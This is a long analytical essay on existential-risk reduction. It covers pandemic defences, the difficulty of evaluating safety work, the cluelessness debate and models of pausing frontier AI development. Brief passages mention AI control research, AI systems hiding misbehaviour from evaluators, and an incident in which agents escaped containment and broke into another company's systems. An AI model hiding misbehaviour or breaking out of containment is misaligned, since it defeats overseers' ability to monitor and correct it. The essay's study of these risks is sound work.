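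Respirators might be one alternative. A well-fitting N95 mask filters out at least 95% of the particles in its standard test, and reusable rubber respirators can do better, but they only help if people wear them. In a trial covering about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, which used cloth and surgical masks rather than respirators, a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 fell by only about 9%. Many more people would presumably comply if they were frightened enough, but by then there might not be enough respirators for everyone.

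To prevent civilisation from collapsing, respirators have to let the people who supply food, water and power keep working through a pandemic that would otherwise keep them at home, even if other people are less well protected. If a country has 50 million such workers and a reusable respirator costs $30, equipping them all would cost $1.5 billion, which is a lot for a charity but very little for a large government. Someone would still have to store the respirators, replace the filters and hand them out within days, and workers would need some protection for their families too. The effects of respirators and clean air also multiply. If clean air halves an R of 6 and respirators then cut what remains by 70%, R falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks.

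People can't respond to a pandemic they don't know about. Esvelt worries about a "stealth" pathogen that infects most of the world before it makes anyone noticeably ill, as HIV did on a smaller scale. Wastewater monitoring is the natural defence. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewers, and health officials offered children extra vaccine doses before anyone in the city was known to be paralysed.

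An unknown virus is much harder to spot in sewage than a known one. Detecting it requires sequencing large amounts of genetic material and noticing that some of it is becoming more common. If infections double every three days, a system that raises the alarm when one person in 100,000 has been infected, instead of one in 1,000, gives almost seven doublings of extra warning, or about 20 days. If they double every month, it gives more than six months. To matter for extinction, though, the alarm has to convince governments to act while hardly anyone is sick. That may be the least reliable step, since many governments hesitated in early 2020 even when people were visibly dying.

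Screening DNA orders is meant to stop a pandemic from starting. Companies that make DNA can check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. According to a presentation on the California State Assembly's website, 36 of 38 suppliers in one test shipped orders that they should have refused. Most of this is fixable, because the suppliers could have asked questions and didn't. But a malicious customer needs only one careless supplier. If 36 of the 38 started screening properly and the other two didn't, the danger would fall by much less than 36/38. Screening therefore has to be close to universal, which probably means requiring it by law in every country with a DNA industry.

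Screening also fits less neatly into this group than the others do. A company can't recognise a dangerous sequence without some record of which sequences are dangerous, and a full list would be valuable to people who want to cause harm. Engineers have built systems that compare an order with an encrypted list, so that neither the customer nor the company can read the list. Somebody still has to decide what goes on it, however, and each newly discovered pandemic-capable virus is another one that screeners have to catch.

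## Why safe and effective routes are hard to identify in advance

The researchers in Lima knew that ultraviolet lamps worked because they could compare how many guinea pigs caught tuberculosis with the lamps on and with them off. People working on existential risk can't test their efforts this way. It would be too late to learn from a catastrophe once it happened, and if none happened, they couldn't tell whether their work had prevented one or whether none was coming anyway.

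Suppose a funder thinks a programme is equally likely to have halved a 1% yearly risk of extinction or to have done nothing. Humanity then survives the next twenty years. The chance of this was about 90% if the programme worked and 82% if it didn't, so the funder's confidence that it worked should rise from 50% to only 52.5%. Some would question even that small rise, because nobody would have been around to record the opposite result.

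Funders therefore rely on indirect evidence such as test scores, published papers, new laws and near misses. Near misses are probably the most informative, because something has gone wrong. OpenAI learned that its containment had failed when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but a summer without incidents would not have shown that the containment worked.

### The missing measurement

Proposals to slow AI development show how much depends on this gap. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models such proposals using a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is

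$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The probability is a little below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

The model includes two sources of hazard. The first is running an AI system of a given ability, which adds danger every month it continues. The second is training a more capable system, which is dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave. This second hazard depends on how far capabilities advance, not how quickly. Slowing down therefore adds months of danger from existing systems and does not by itself make training stronger ones less dangerous. It lowers the total risk only if researchers use the extra time to make the systems safer.

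Gan points out that nobody has measured how much AI safety research reduces the hazard, and so has to fit a value to the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's delay adds 12 months at a hazard of 0.5% a month, or 0.06 in total, and that the development still to come carries a total hazard of 0.5. The delay lowers the risk only if the extra year of research cuts that 0.5 by more than 12%. A regulator who can't tell whether the research would cut it by 5% or 50% doesn't know whether the delay would raise or lower the risk.

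Poor measurement may also hold safety research back. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that as AI systems take over more AI research, they may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, because safety is harder to measure. An automated researcher can try a thousand changes and keep the best only if it can score them reliably, and a system that hides its misbehaviour makes the scores unreliable.

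Chan and colleagues want companies to track whether automation helps their safety teams as much as their other teams. They suggest separate tests of how well AI does safety research and other research, surveys of staff, and randomised comparisons of human and AI researchers. These would be useful, and at least the surveys would be cheap. But a company could find that its safety team now works twice as fast and still not know how much the team's findings reduce risk.

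### Why failure is hard to interpret

Failure can be hard to learn from, just as success can be hard to recognise. In an online discussion, one participant doubted that early alignment research could show that governments need to take drastic action, because an approach can stall for several reasons. The task may be too hard for anyone, the approach may be wrong, the researchers may not be clever enough, or they may have started too early. A funder should press for drastic policies in the first case, change the approach in the second, hire different people in the third and wait in the fourth.

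Suppose a funder gives each of these four explanations a 20% chance before the work begins, and gives the remaining 20% to nothing being wrong. The work is certain to stall if something is wrong and has an even chance of stalling if nothing is. If it stalls, each of the four explanations rises to 22%, and the chance that nothing is wrong falls to 11%. The funder is now more confident that something is wrong but still can't tell which of the four explanations is more likely.

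Some approaches fail because they cannot work, and others because they are tried too early. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, which no chemical process can do. Many researchers gave up on neural networks around 1970, and the approach looked like a mistake for long periods afterwards. It came to dominate AI after 2012, once computers were fast enough and researchers had enough data. In 1975, a sceptic could have cited a similar record of failure against both approaches.

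More evidence can show whether an attempt failed because of the team or because the task is too hard. If a second team gets much further with the same approach, the first team was probably the problem. If ten good teams fail with ten different approaches, the task is probably too hard, at least for now. Gathering this evidence takes many people and a lot of time, which a small field with a deadline may not have.

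### Whether choosing a route requires the solution

Judging alignment research in advance also seems circular. To know whether the research lowers the risk, someone apparently has to know what would make a very capable AI system safe, which is what the research is supposed to find out. If this is right, nobody can write a credible plan until the problem is mostly solved, and a funder who insists on a plan will never pay for the early work.

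Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, which suggests one way around the problem. It takes a while to work out which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can check in a minute. If safety methods were like this, developers could collect proposals from anyone, including AI systems they didn't trust, and keep the ones that passed.

The claim that a system is safe covers everything the system might do, so checking is better at ruling out bad routes than at confirming good ones. Cryptography has a similar problem. MD5, a method for producing short digital fingerprints of files, was released in 1992 and was soon used across the internet. In 2004 researchers found two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Such pairs should be practically impossible to find if a method is secure. Anyone could check that MD5 had failed, but twelve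 years without a successful attack had not shown that it was secure. Cryptographers can replace a broken method, but the developers of a very capable AI system may not get the chance to replace theirs.

A researcher may also show that solving one part of a problem would solve the whole problem, without knowing how to solve that part. In 1986 the mathematician Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem, which had been open for about 350 years, would follow from a conjecture about a family of equations called elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles then spent years trying to prove enough of the conjecture. He knew from the start that this would settle the theorem, but he had no guarantee that he could do it until he succeeded in 1994.

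Parts of biosecurity resemble this. Before designing a respirator, an engineer can work out how far it would have to cut transmission to end an outbreak, without knowing which virus will cause the outbreak. Alignment has no agreed equivalent of Ribet's theorem. Critch doubts that solving alignment completely would remove most of the danger, so he and Christiano disagree about which result would be enough. Still, some measures belong in almost any plan. For instance, if thieves can copy a company's AI models, its other safeguards won't protect anyone from those thieves.

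Experts may also be able to recognise a good route before they can explain why it is good. One response to the literature on cluelessness points out that mathematicians can often tell whether a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. But they learned to do this by watching others settle a great many conjectures, and their judgement can still be wrong. For example, J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that a well-known formula sometimes underestimates how many primes there are below a given number, even though it overestimates for every number anyone has checked. People working on existential risk have had no comparable supply of settled cases to learn from.

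Early research can reveal how hard a problem is, even if it doesn't solve it. Suppose a full programme would cost £100 million and has a 10% chance of resting on a sound idea. Suppose also that a £2 million trial would pass every sound idea and expose nine out of ten unsound ones. If the trial came first, only 19% of ideas would go on to the full programme. The expected cost, including the trial, would fall from £100 million to £21 million, and the chance of funding a sound idea would stay the same.

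This reply works only if the trial can separate sound ideas from unsound ones, which brings back the problem of ambiguous failure. Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders was a good trial in this respect, because the team changed direction when a simpler technique did better. A funder can ask in advance which result would persuade the researchers to stop. If the researchers can't name one, the funder probably won't learn much from the trial about how hard the problem is.

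These replies show that the problem is only partly circular. People can rule out some routes, and sometimes show that a particular result would be enough, without having the whole solution. But each reply depends on knowing roughly what success would look like, which is much easier for a respirator than for a superintelligence.

### When the sign is uncertain

Suppose a project has a probability p of lowering a risk by some amount, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. (This leaves out the chance that it does nothing, which Christiano considers the bigger worry.) If the reduction would be worth B, the expected value is

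$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B$$

Suppose a project will either help or do an equal amount of harm. With a 75% chance of helping, it is worth half as much as one that is certain to help. At 51%, it is worth only 2% as much. It can still be worth pursuing, since one problem can easily be more than fifty times as important as another. But a new consideration that lowers the chance of helping from 51% to 49% turns a small expected gain into an expected loss of the same size.

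Finding out the sign is therefore very valuable. A funder who could learn in advance whether the 51% project would help would pay for it only if it would, and the expected value would rise from 0.02B to 0.51B. Even a poor test is worth having. If an expert review gives the right answer 60% of the time, and the funder pays only for projects that pass, the expected value is

$$(0.51 \times 0.6 - 0.49 \times 0.4)B = 0.11B$$

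or more than five times the value of going ahead without a review.

In 2020, Luke Muehlhauser, who handled Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, said that stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Many other goals in the field raised similar doubts. His team often thought that uncertainty about whether a goal would help or harm reduced its expected value too much for them to make it a priority.

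Some people pursue a route even though they think it could do serious harm. One Anthropic employee wrote that he works on capabilities because he thinks it reduces existential risk on balance, but that there is around a 25% chance that this is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. If his work is beneficial in the other 75% of cases, it does good in expectation as long as the harm would be less than three times as large as the benefit. Since he describes the possible harm as immense, that can't be assumed. He also thinks the same work is probably quite bad for the world at other AI companies, so his case depends on Anthropic being different from its competitors.

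Estimates like this can also be hard to interpret. In another discussion, someone put the chance that "we'd be fine" without any coordination at about 50%. A respondent asked whether the estimate covered all existential risks or only AI, whether it ran until human-level AI arrived or until the end of the universe, and whether "fine" meant survival or a nearly ideal future. A 50% estimate under one interpretation is compatible with almost any estimate under the others.

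Karnofsky's odds of worse than 51 to 49 cover every consequence of his work, not just its effect on the risk from AI. He expects the odds to get closer to 50-50 as people learn about more remote considerations.

A project can have near-even odds of doing harm and still have positive expected value. Suppose its intended benefit is worth 1, and its unforeseen effects are equally likely to be worth +40 or −40. The total is either 41 or −39, so the project has an even chance of making the world worse. Its expected value is still 1, the same as if there were no unforeseen effects. Whether Karnofsky's odds should discourage anyone depends on whether the unforeseen effects average out to zero.

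### Simple and complex cluelessness

In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished cases where unforeseen effects average out from cases where we can't assume they do.

Suppose you help someone across a road and hold up the traffic for a few seconds. Some of the drivers will get home slightly later and conceive different children, whose descendants may include a tyrant or a great doctor. These effects could easily outweigh the help you gave. But you have no more reason to expect a tyrant if you help than if you don't, so you can ignore the possibility. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

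Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss because we have some reason to think the unforeseeable effects of one option would tend to be better, some reason to think the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. RLHF is a good example. The effects of holding up traffic are random, but there are specific arguments that RLHF helped safety research and that it fuelled a commercial race, and we can't assume these arguments are equally strong.

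A small bonus can show whether someone considers two options equally good. If they do, adding a £100 donation to a hospital to one option should settle the choice. Someone torn between working for a careful AI company and campaigning for a pause in AI development would probably still be torn after the donation was added to one of them. This suggests they have no definite estimate of how the two compare.

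Some philosophers conclude that we should represent such beliefs by a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If we can say only that p lies between 40% and 60%, the expected value in the formula above lies between −0.2B and +0.2B. Under a common decision rule called maximality, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value for every probability in the range. By this rule, neither going ahead with the project nor refraining is better than the other.

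### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni takes this further in a series of posts from 2025. He addresses impartial altruists, meaning people who want to do as much good as possible and count everyone equally, wherever and whenever they live. His argument is that they have no justified reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates it as three premises:

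1. The normative premise: to justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, it isn't enough that A follows a sensible rule of thumb. We need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would give A the higher expected value.
2. The conceptual premise: if our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect the ideal reasoner to favour A, to favour B or to rate them equally. We should not assign each action a precise expected value, and we should not force ourselves to make a best guess either.
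3. The empirical premise: for any two actions we might compare, our picture really is that coarse.

The empirical premise relies on what DiGiovanni calls unawareness. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to us, and we understand others only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers a huge number of futures that might differ greatly in value. He also points to past discoveries that reversed people's conclusions. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might want to build superintelligence quickly to protect humanity from other dangers. More such discoveries probably remain to be made, and the ideas that occur to us may be a biased sample.

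His 2025 series applies this to AI control, which means precautions to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad aims. One pair of estimates in his example gives the following results, with the value of each future on an arbitrary scale:

| Long-term outcome | Change in its probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI settles space | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
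| Benevolent humans settle space | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect of the work | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

In both cases the work makes a rogue AI takeover less likely, as its designers intended. The second estimate makes the work harmful because it assigns a lower value to a future run by benevolent humans than to one run by a rogue AI. Many readers will dismiss that ranking, but another pair of his estimates keeps the values fixed and varies only the effects of the work. The total is +0.0005 if control research makes a rogue takeover less likely by half a percentage point, and −0.0045 if it makes a takeover more likely by the same amount, with the probabilities of the other outcomes adjusted to match.

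DiGiovanni calls the inputs wild guesses, so we can't use the example to work out how uncertain we should be. But it does show that a project may fail to steer the world towards the outcome it aims for and that, separately, the outcome may be worth less than its supporters think.

He doesn't think the argument makes ordinary decisions impossible. People who eat a sandwich, for example, understand roughly how sandwiches work and have eaten plenty of them safely. The argument also doesn't imply that nothing matters, because it doesn't affect other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion.

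### Replies from the 2026 competition

In June 2026, when the restatement came out, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Competition* invited people to refute it. Aldred (2026) reports in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that people submitted 76 essays. The three judges awarded prizes to three essays but withheld a top prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not changed their minds significantly. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so the verdict isn't neutral, though the other two agreed with it.

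The prize-winning essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley grants that our probabilities are imprecise and denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose our evidence is compatible with two views of AI, one on which careful companies do the most good and one on which a pause does. The values below are invented:

| Option | If careful companies help most | If a pause helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Work at a careful company | +10 | −10 |
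| Campaign for a pause | −10 | +10 |
| A badly planned third project | −1 | −1 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | 0 | 0 |

Neither of the first two options beats the third on both views, so maximality doesn't justify preferring either of them. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two beats the third on both views. At least one preference is therefore justified, contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion that none is. Thornley also objects to the normative premise because it would let someone choose the third project even though it isn't the best option on either view.

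One judge liked the argument but doubted that it would help much in practice. The argument rules out options that nobody should choose and leaves the ones that are best on some view, though these may be terrible on another. Working at a careful AI company and campaigning against it both remain, so the argument doesn't help someone choose between them. The judge also wasn't sure that people can identify the bad options in real life, or that they have to prefer a coin toss.

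Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* disputes the step from imprecision to incomparability, which is part of the conceptual premise. Under maximality, A and B are unranked even if A does better on 999 out of 1,000 reasonable sets of probabilities, just as they would be if each did better on half of them. Vinding suggests measuring how strongly the evidence favours A. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If A ranges from −1 to 9 and B from −5 to 5, the midpoints are 4 and 0, each half-width is 5, and A is better to a degree of 4/10, or 0.4.

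This is closer to how people weigh mixed evidence, but the result depends heavily on where the ranges end. If the worst reasonable estimate for A is −50 instead of −1, its midpoint drops to −20.5 and the formula favours B. One judge objected that the limits of what counts as reasonable are too vague for us to apply the formula with any confidence. That is a serious problem for work on existential risk, where people disagree most about the extreme cases.

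The third winner, *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (published under the pen name Impartial Partially; EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026), denies the normative premise. Bracketing means setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. The essay applies this to an action's effects on each person instead of adding up a total. If one action is better for somebody than another, and we have no grounds to think it worse for anyone else, we should choose it. The judges found this well argued, but they pointed out that even handing out malaria nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. We can't tell how to balance these effects, so the method may still give no answer.

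Marc Moffett, a philosopher whose essay made the shortlist, also denies the normative premise. Imagine an altruist who has compared two charities as carefully as she can and found no reason to prefer either. If she tosses a coin to decide, her choice is arbitrary, but she still acts out of altruism. Moffett thinks the same is true when her evidence runs out before she can complete the comparison. This is a good defence of acting on the evidence we can get, but it doesn't show that the action we pick has better consequences, which is what people usually mean when they claim that their work reduces existential risk.

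Another entry argues that if unawareness rules out judgements about the far future, it should also rule out everyday ones, such as whether a sandwich is safe to eat, since nobody can list every way it might kill them. On this view, forecasting gets gradually harder as we move from dice to politics to the distant future, but there is no point at which a best guess becomes worthless. This denies both the conceptual and the empirical premise. DiGiovanni answers that a best guess does become worthless once the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That answer is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't settle whether a particular project is past that point.

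A short story in the competition addresses this gap in the empirical premise. Its characters ride a train whose stops are decisions about preventing catastrophe, and they have to get off before the decisions become arbitrary. The first decision is to refrain from pressing a button that would certainly end humanity. Later ones include stopping a hostile superintelligence, stopping a coalition of bioengineers from releasing a pandemic, and trying to persuade the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously. Almost everyone accepts the first decision, even though it has consequences across all of time. At later stops, more can go wrong. For example, a failed attack might have taught humanity to protect itself, and a campaign about nuclear weapons might draw attention away from AI.

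The story doesn't show where to get off, and its main guide leaves well before the first realistic decision, but it does clarify what each side has to prove. Supporters of a project have to show that it is similar enough to the early stops, while DiGiovanni has to show that every real project comes after the point where judgement fails. His argument is much more convincing when applied to "build the AI safety community" than to "keep this virus in a secure laboratory".

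Other people find the conclusion harder to believe than any of the premises. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* questions whether we could be clueless even about whether to learn more, since knowledge is useful for almost any goal. DiGiovanni's reply to a similar proposal was that exploring can backfire too, and that nobody knows how long it would have to continue before it became useful. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares cluelessness with radical scepticism. We usually keep believing in the external world even though we can't prove to a determined sceptic that it exists. But our beliefs about the external world have survived constant testing, unlike our beliefs about effects on the far future.

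DiGiovanni argues that even people who are sure he is wrong should work out where, because the answer affects what they should do. Someone who denies the normative premise by bracketing should arguably concentrate on helping people in the near term. Someone who denies the conceptual premise and trusts best guesses should look for work that still seems best after including the strange, remote considerations. Someone who accepts both premises but thinks a few cautious steps are justified, such as saving money until we know more, should take those steps and give up on more ambitious projects.

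His argument barely affects a narrower justification for work on existential risk. A funder may only want to make it less likely that people alive today will die in a catastrophe. That requires judging the work's effects over the next few decades rather than over the whole future, though it can still be uncertain whether the work helps or harms, for all the reasons that apply to RLHF and bird flu research. The funder also has to give up the claim that the work is worth millions of years of future life, and accept the much smaller value that Thorstad's model assigns to a safer century.

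## Acting without a complete plan

Few people who work on existential risk claim to have a complete plan, and some have tried to say what to do in the meantime. *Call to Vigilance*, published in September 2021, concluded a series of essays in which Karnofsky argued that AI would probably transform the world this century. He didn't end with the usual call to action, because too many questions were still open about which actions help and which do harm.

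### Getting ready

Karnofsky asked for vigilance instead. He wanted readers to take any action that is "robustly" good, meaning good on every reasonable view of the future, and otherwise put themselves in a better position to act later. They could learn about AI, technology policy or national security, move their careers toward these fields when a chance came up, and meet others who shared their concerns. He also asked them to fill in a form about their skills, because he often needed a particular kind of person and didn't know where to find one.

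A companion essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Karnofsky, 2021), explains why so few actions qualify by describing two frames. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing powerful AI too fast, so the leading country should slow down and negotiate with its rivals. In the "competition" frame, what matters is who develops it, so a country with good values should speed up and stay ahead. The most important step under each frame therefore looks harmful under the other.

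Karnofsky thinks the choice between racing to build AI and holding back depends mainly on how hard alignment is. In an invented example, the future is worth 1 if a decent government controls aligned AI, 0.5 if a repressive one does, and 0 if misaligned AI takes over. Racing raises the decent government's chance of building AI first from 50% to 80%. If alignment is easy, AI has a 98% chance of being aligned with a race and 99% without one, so racing is worth 0.88 and holding back 0.74. If alignment is hard, those chances fall to 40% and 60%, so racing is worth 0.36 and holding back 0.45.

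He worried that people would overrate competition because it gives them something exciting to do immediately. It is also easier to explain. If someone tells a friend that AI will be both powerful and dangerous, the friend may notice only that it will be powerful, and help the country they favor build it first.

Karnofsky thought four things would help under either frame: alignment research, research on strategic questions, making governments and societies more humane, and spreading these ideas and building a community around them. Critics have since questioned at least two of the four. His examples of alignment research included training models on human feedback, which some people now blame for the commercial rush into AI. Spreading concern about AI also helped create the companies that are now racing to build it. People who move into AI careers can easily end up working at one of them, and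 Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

The other two, more humane governments and strategic research, have drawn less criticism. It is hard to see how more humane governments would raise the risk, but also hard to see how a reader could bring them about. Strategic research costs little and its mistakes are usually easy to correct, but it helps only if somebody acts on the findings.

Karnofsky has since become more optimistic about finding useful work. In his introduction to a later interview, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reports Karnofsky's view that the old shortage of concrete tasks has "reversed completely", and that people with almost any skill can now help. This answers the complaint that nobody knows where to begin. It doesn't remove the doubt about whether the work will help or harm, since a concrete task can still speed up the wrong thing.

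Preparing to act is easier to defend than acting, but it only postpones the doubt about which actions will help. People who have gained skills, money and influence will do more harm if they later choose badly. They are betting that they will know more by then and that the danger won't arrive first.

### When one optimist is enough

Many risky steps need only one willing person. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that this makes harmful steps too common, even if everyone involved wants only the common good.

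Suppose an action, such as publishing a dangerous finding, has a true value of −1, but nobody knows this. Each person who could act estimates the value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that nobody goes ahead is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the action happens 58% of the time. With twenty people, it happens 97% of the time.

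Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem of acting when others hold back to the winner's curse at auctions. The bidder who values the item most highly wins, and so has likely paid too much. Similarly, the person who acts is probably the one who has overestimated the benefits most.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which people can follow in several ways. They can share their evidence before anyone acts, defer to the group, or allow privately for the fact that they are probably the optimist. The obvious alternative is to give everyone a veto, but this creates the opposite problem. If the true value is +1, at least one of five people will wrongly object 58% of the time. The table compares the rules for five independent people:

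| Rule | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Good action (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Anyone may block | 0.01% | 42% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Each acts only if their own estimate is above 0.83 | 16% | 99% |

The last rule is useful for people who can't talk to one another. A researcher who suspects that four others have made the same discovery can require a stronger reason before publishing it.

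All these figures depend on people making mistakes independently. If all five have read the same papers and have the same friends, they may all make the same mistake, and a vote is then little better than one person's opinion. The people who founded AI companies out of concern for safety had discussed the idea with others who thought much like them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, defends people who act alone. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity, since mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. That is a serious objection to conformity as a general rule. But people remember the mavericks who were right, and humanity survived the mistakes of those who were wrong. A long record of survivable mistakes is less reassuring when an action could contribute to extinction.

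The curse also makes restraint fragile. If ten companies could build a dangerous system and nine hold back, the tenth can still build it.

### When slowing down lowers the risk

The most ambitious proposal for acting without a full plan is to gain time to find one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that in some realistic scenarios, AI will kill or disempower everyone unless developers hold back long enough for alignment research to catch up.

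Gan's model of slower AI development can show when delay helps. It follows the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. On the AI Futures Project's judgements, this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that humans lose control. The value of one month's pause, measured as the cut in cumulative hazard, is

$$v = mA - w$$

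where A is the hazard still to come, m is the rate at which a month of safety research shrinks it, and w is the hazard of keeping the present systems running for that month.

At the start of the period, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is only about 0.002, so a month's pause saves about 0.117. Most of the danger is still ahead, and the existing systems are fairly safe. By month 16, a month's pause has negative value because the current system is dangerous to run and research has much less future hazard to remove. A late pause can therefore raise the risk even if safety research works as well as it did at the start.

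The effect of a pause also depends on what the developer does during it. A one-year pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40% if safety research continues at its usual rate. (Gan chose m to produce this result, which matches the AI Futures Project's guess about a system of government risk limits.) If the developer also moves its capabilities researchers' computing power to safety research, and later resumes development at the original pace, the risk falls to 15%.

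Some people would rather save the pause until more capable systems can help with the research. In the model, waiting helps only if later research is more productive and early findings go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is around month 9. Even then, waiting only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down mostly makes things worse. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety leaves less for capabilities research, which lengthens the period from 18 months to 30 and adds 5.4 percentage points to the risk. Making companies use older models for their research adds 16.8 points, because the delay comes near the end, when running the systems is most dangerous.

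One odd exception is a year's pause at the start, which still lowers the risk by 4.7 points. Companies keep getting more chips during the pause, so they pass through the most dangerous levels faster afterwards. But this assumes that training twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If it is more dangerous than that, the faster training after a pause could wipe out the gain.

Research productivity also limits what a government can promise. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 5% a month and delay no milestone by more than a year. Without any safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times that ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 available months. If research is less than 57% as productive as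 the model assumes, no rule can meet both limits.

Once the regulator can be sure of 69% productivity, one policy is enough. The company spends the first year entirely on safety, then develops at the original speed while using all its spare computing power for more safety research. Customers get nothing until the end of the period, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The remaining risk at that level of productivity is 8%.

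These percentages are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. The direction of some results is more useful. An early pause is better than a late one unless research improves a lot and old findings stop being useful, and a pause that nobody uses for research is a poor way to improve safety.

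A company can also do more safety research without slowing down by taking computing power from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that doing this early in the 18-month period would cut a 75% risk to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%. Customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during that period. If the research proved useless, it would not raise the risk unless it also advanced capabilities. That makes this one of the safer options in these models, though it reduces risk much less than a well-used early pause.

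### Getting rivals to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

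Amodei had earlier argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He said he couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop. Critics answered that governments could verify and enforce a deal if they wanted one.

Another objection is that the companies benefit from such rules. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing of powerful models that June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. This objection is a good reason to check who would gain from the details of a rule, such as a testing fee that only a large company could afford. But it is little evidence of whether slower development would lower the risk, because a rule can help both Anthropic and everyone else.

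*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether companies would slow down on their own. It compares three racing companies with three that follow a common limit on capabilities research, set for their joint benefit. Each racing company gains customers by finishing first but bears only part of the extra danger. In the model, the racing companies take 18 months to get through the dangerous period, with a 75% risk. The common limit stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%.

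A company that adopts this limit alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, has a similar weakness. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the companies have as much reason to race after signing it as before.

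In the same model, if every company published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all choose the slower pace voluntarily. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so the result is a poor guide to policy. But it does show how much of the hurry comes from the chance of winning.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about very dangerous systems. It models two companies that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When the hazard is low, they race. When it is high, slowing down together can last but racing can't. In between, either can last, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, so a joint public call might help even if nobody can enforce it. Gan's companies each pick a fixed level of research at the start, so they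 have no chance to reward a rival for slowing down.

Agreements between countries can also raise total risk if they slow the leading country at the wrong time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a rival country starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its early progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less to learn from and takes a year to catch up, which gives the leader some room to pause alone. But rules that slow the leader near the end of the period can lower the risk from its own systems while raising the world's total, because two countries then have highly capable systems at the same time.

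If both countries pause, each needs to be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. Their stocks of chips keep growing, so the time a rival's secret programme would need to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. The monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive, until it costs more than the agreement is worth. With Gan's example values, the two sides can sustain a pause for about 19 months. Shared safety research extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, they can't sustain a pause at all.

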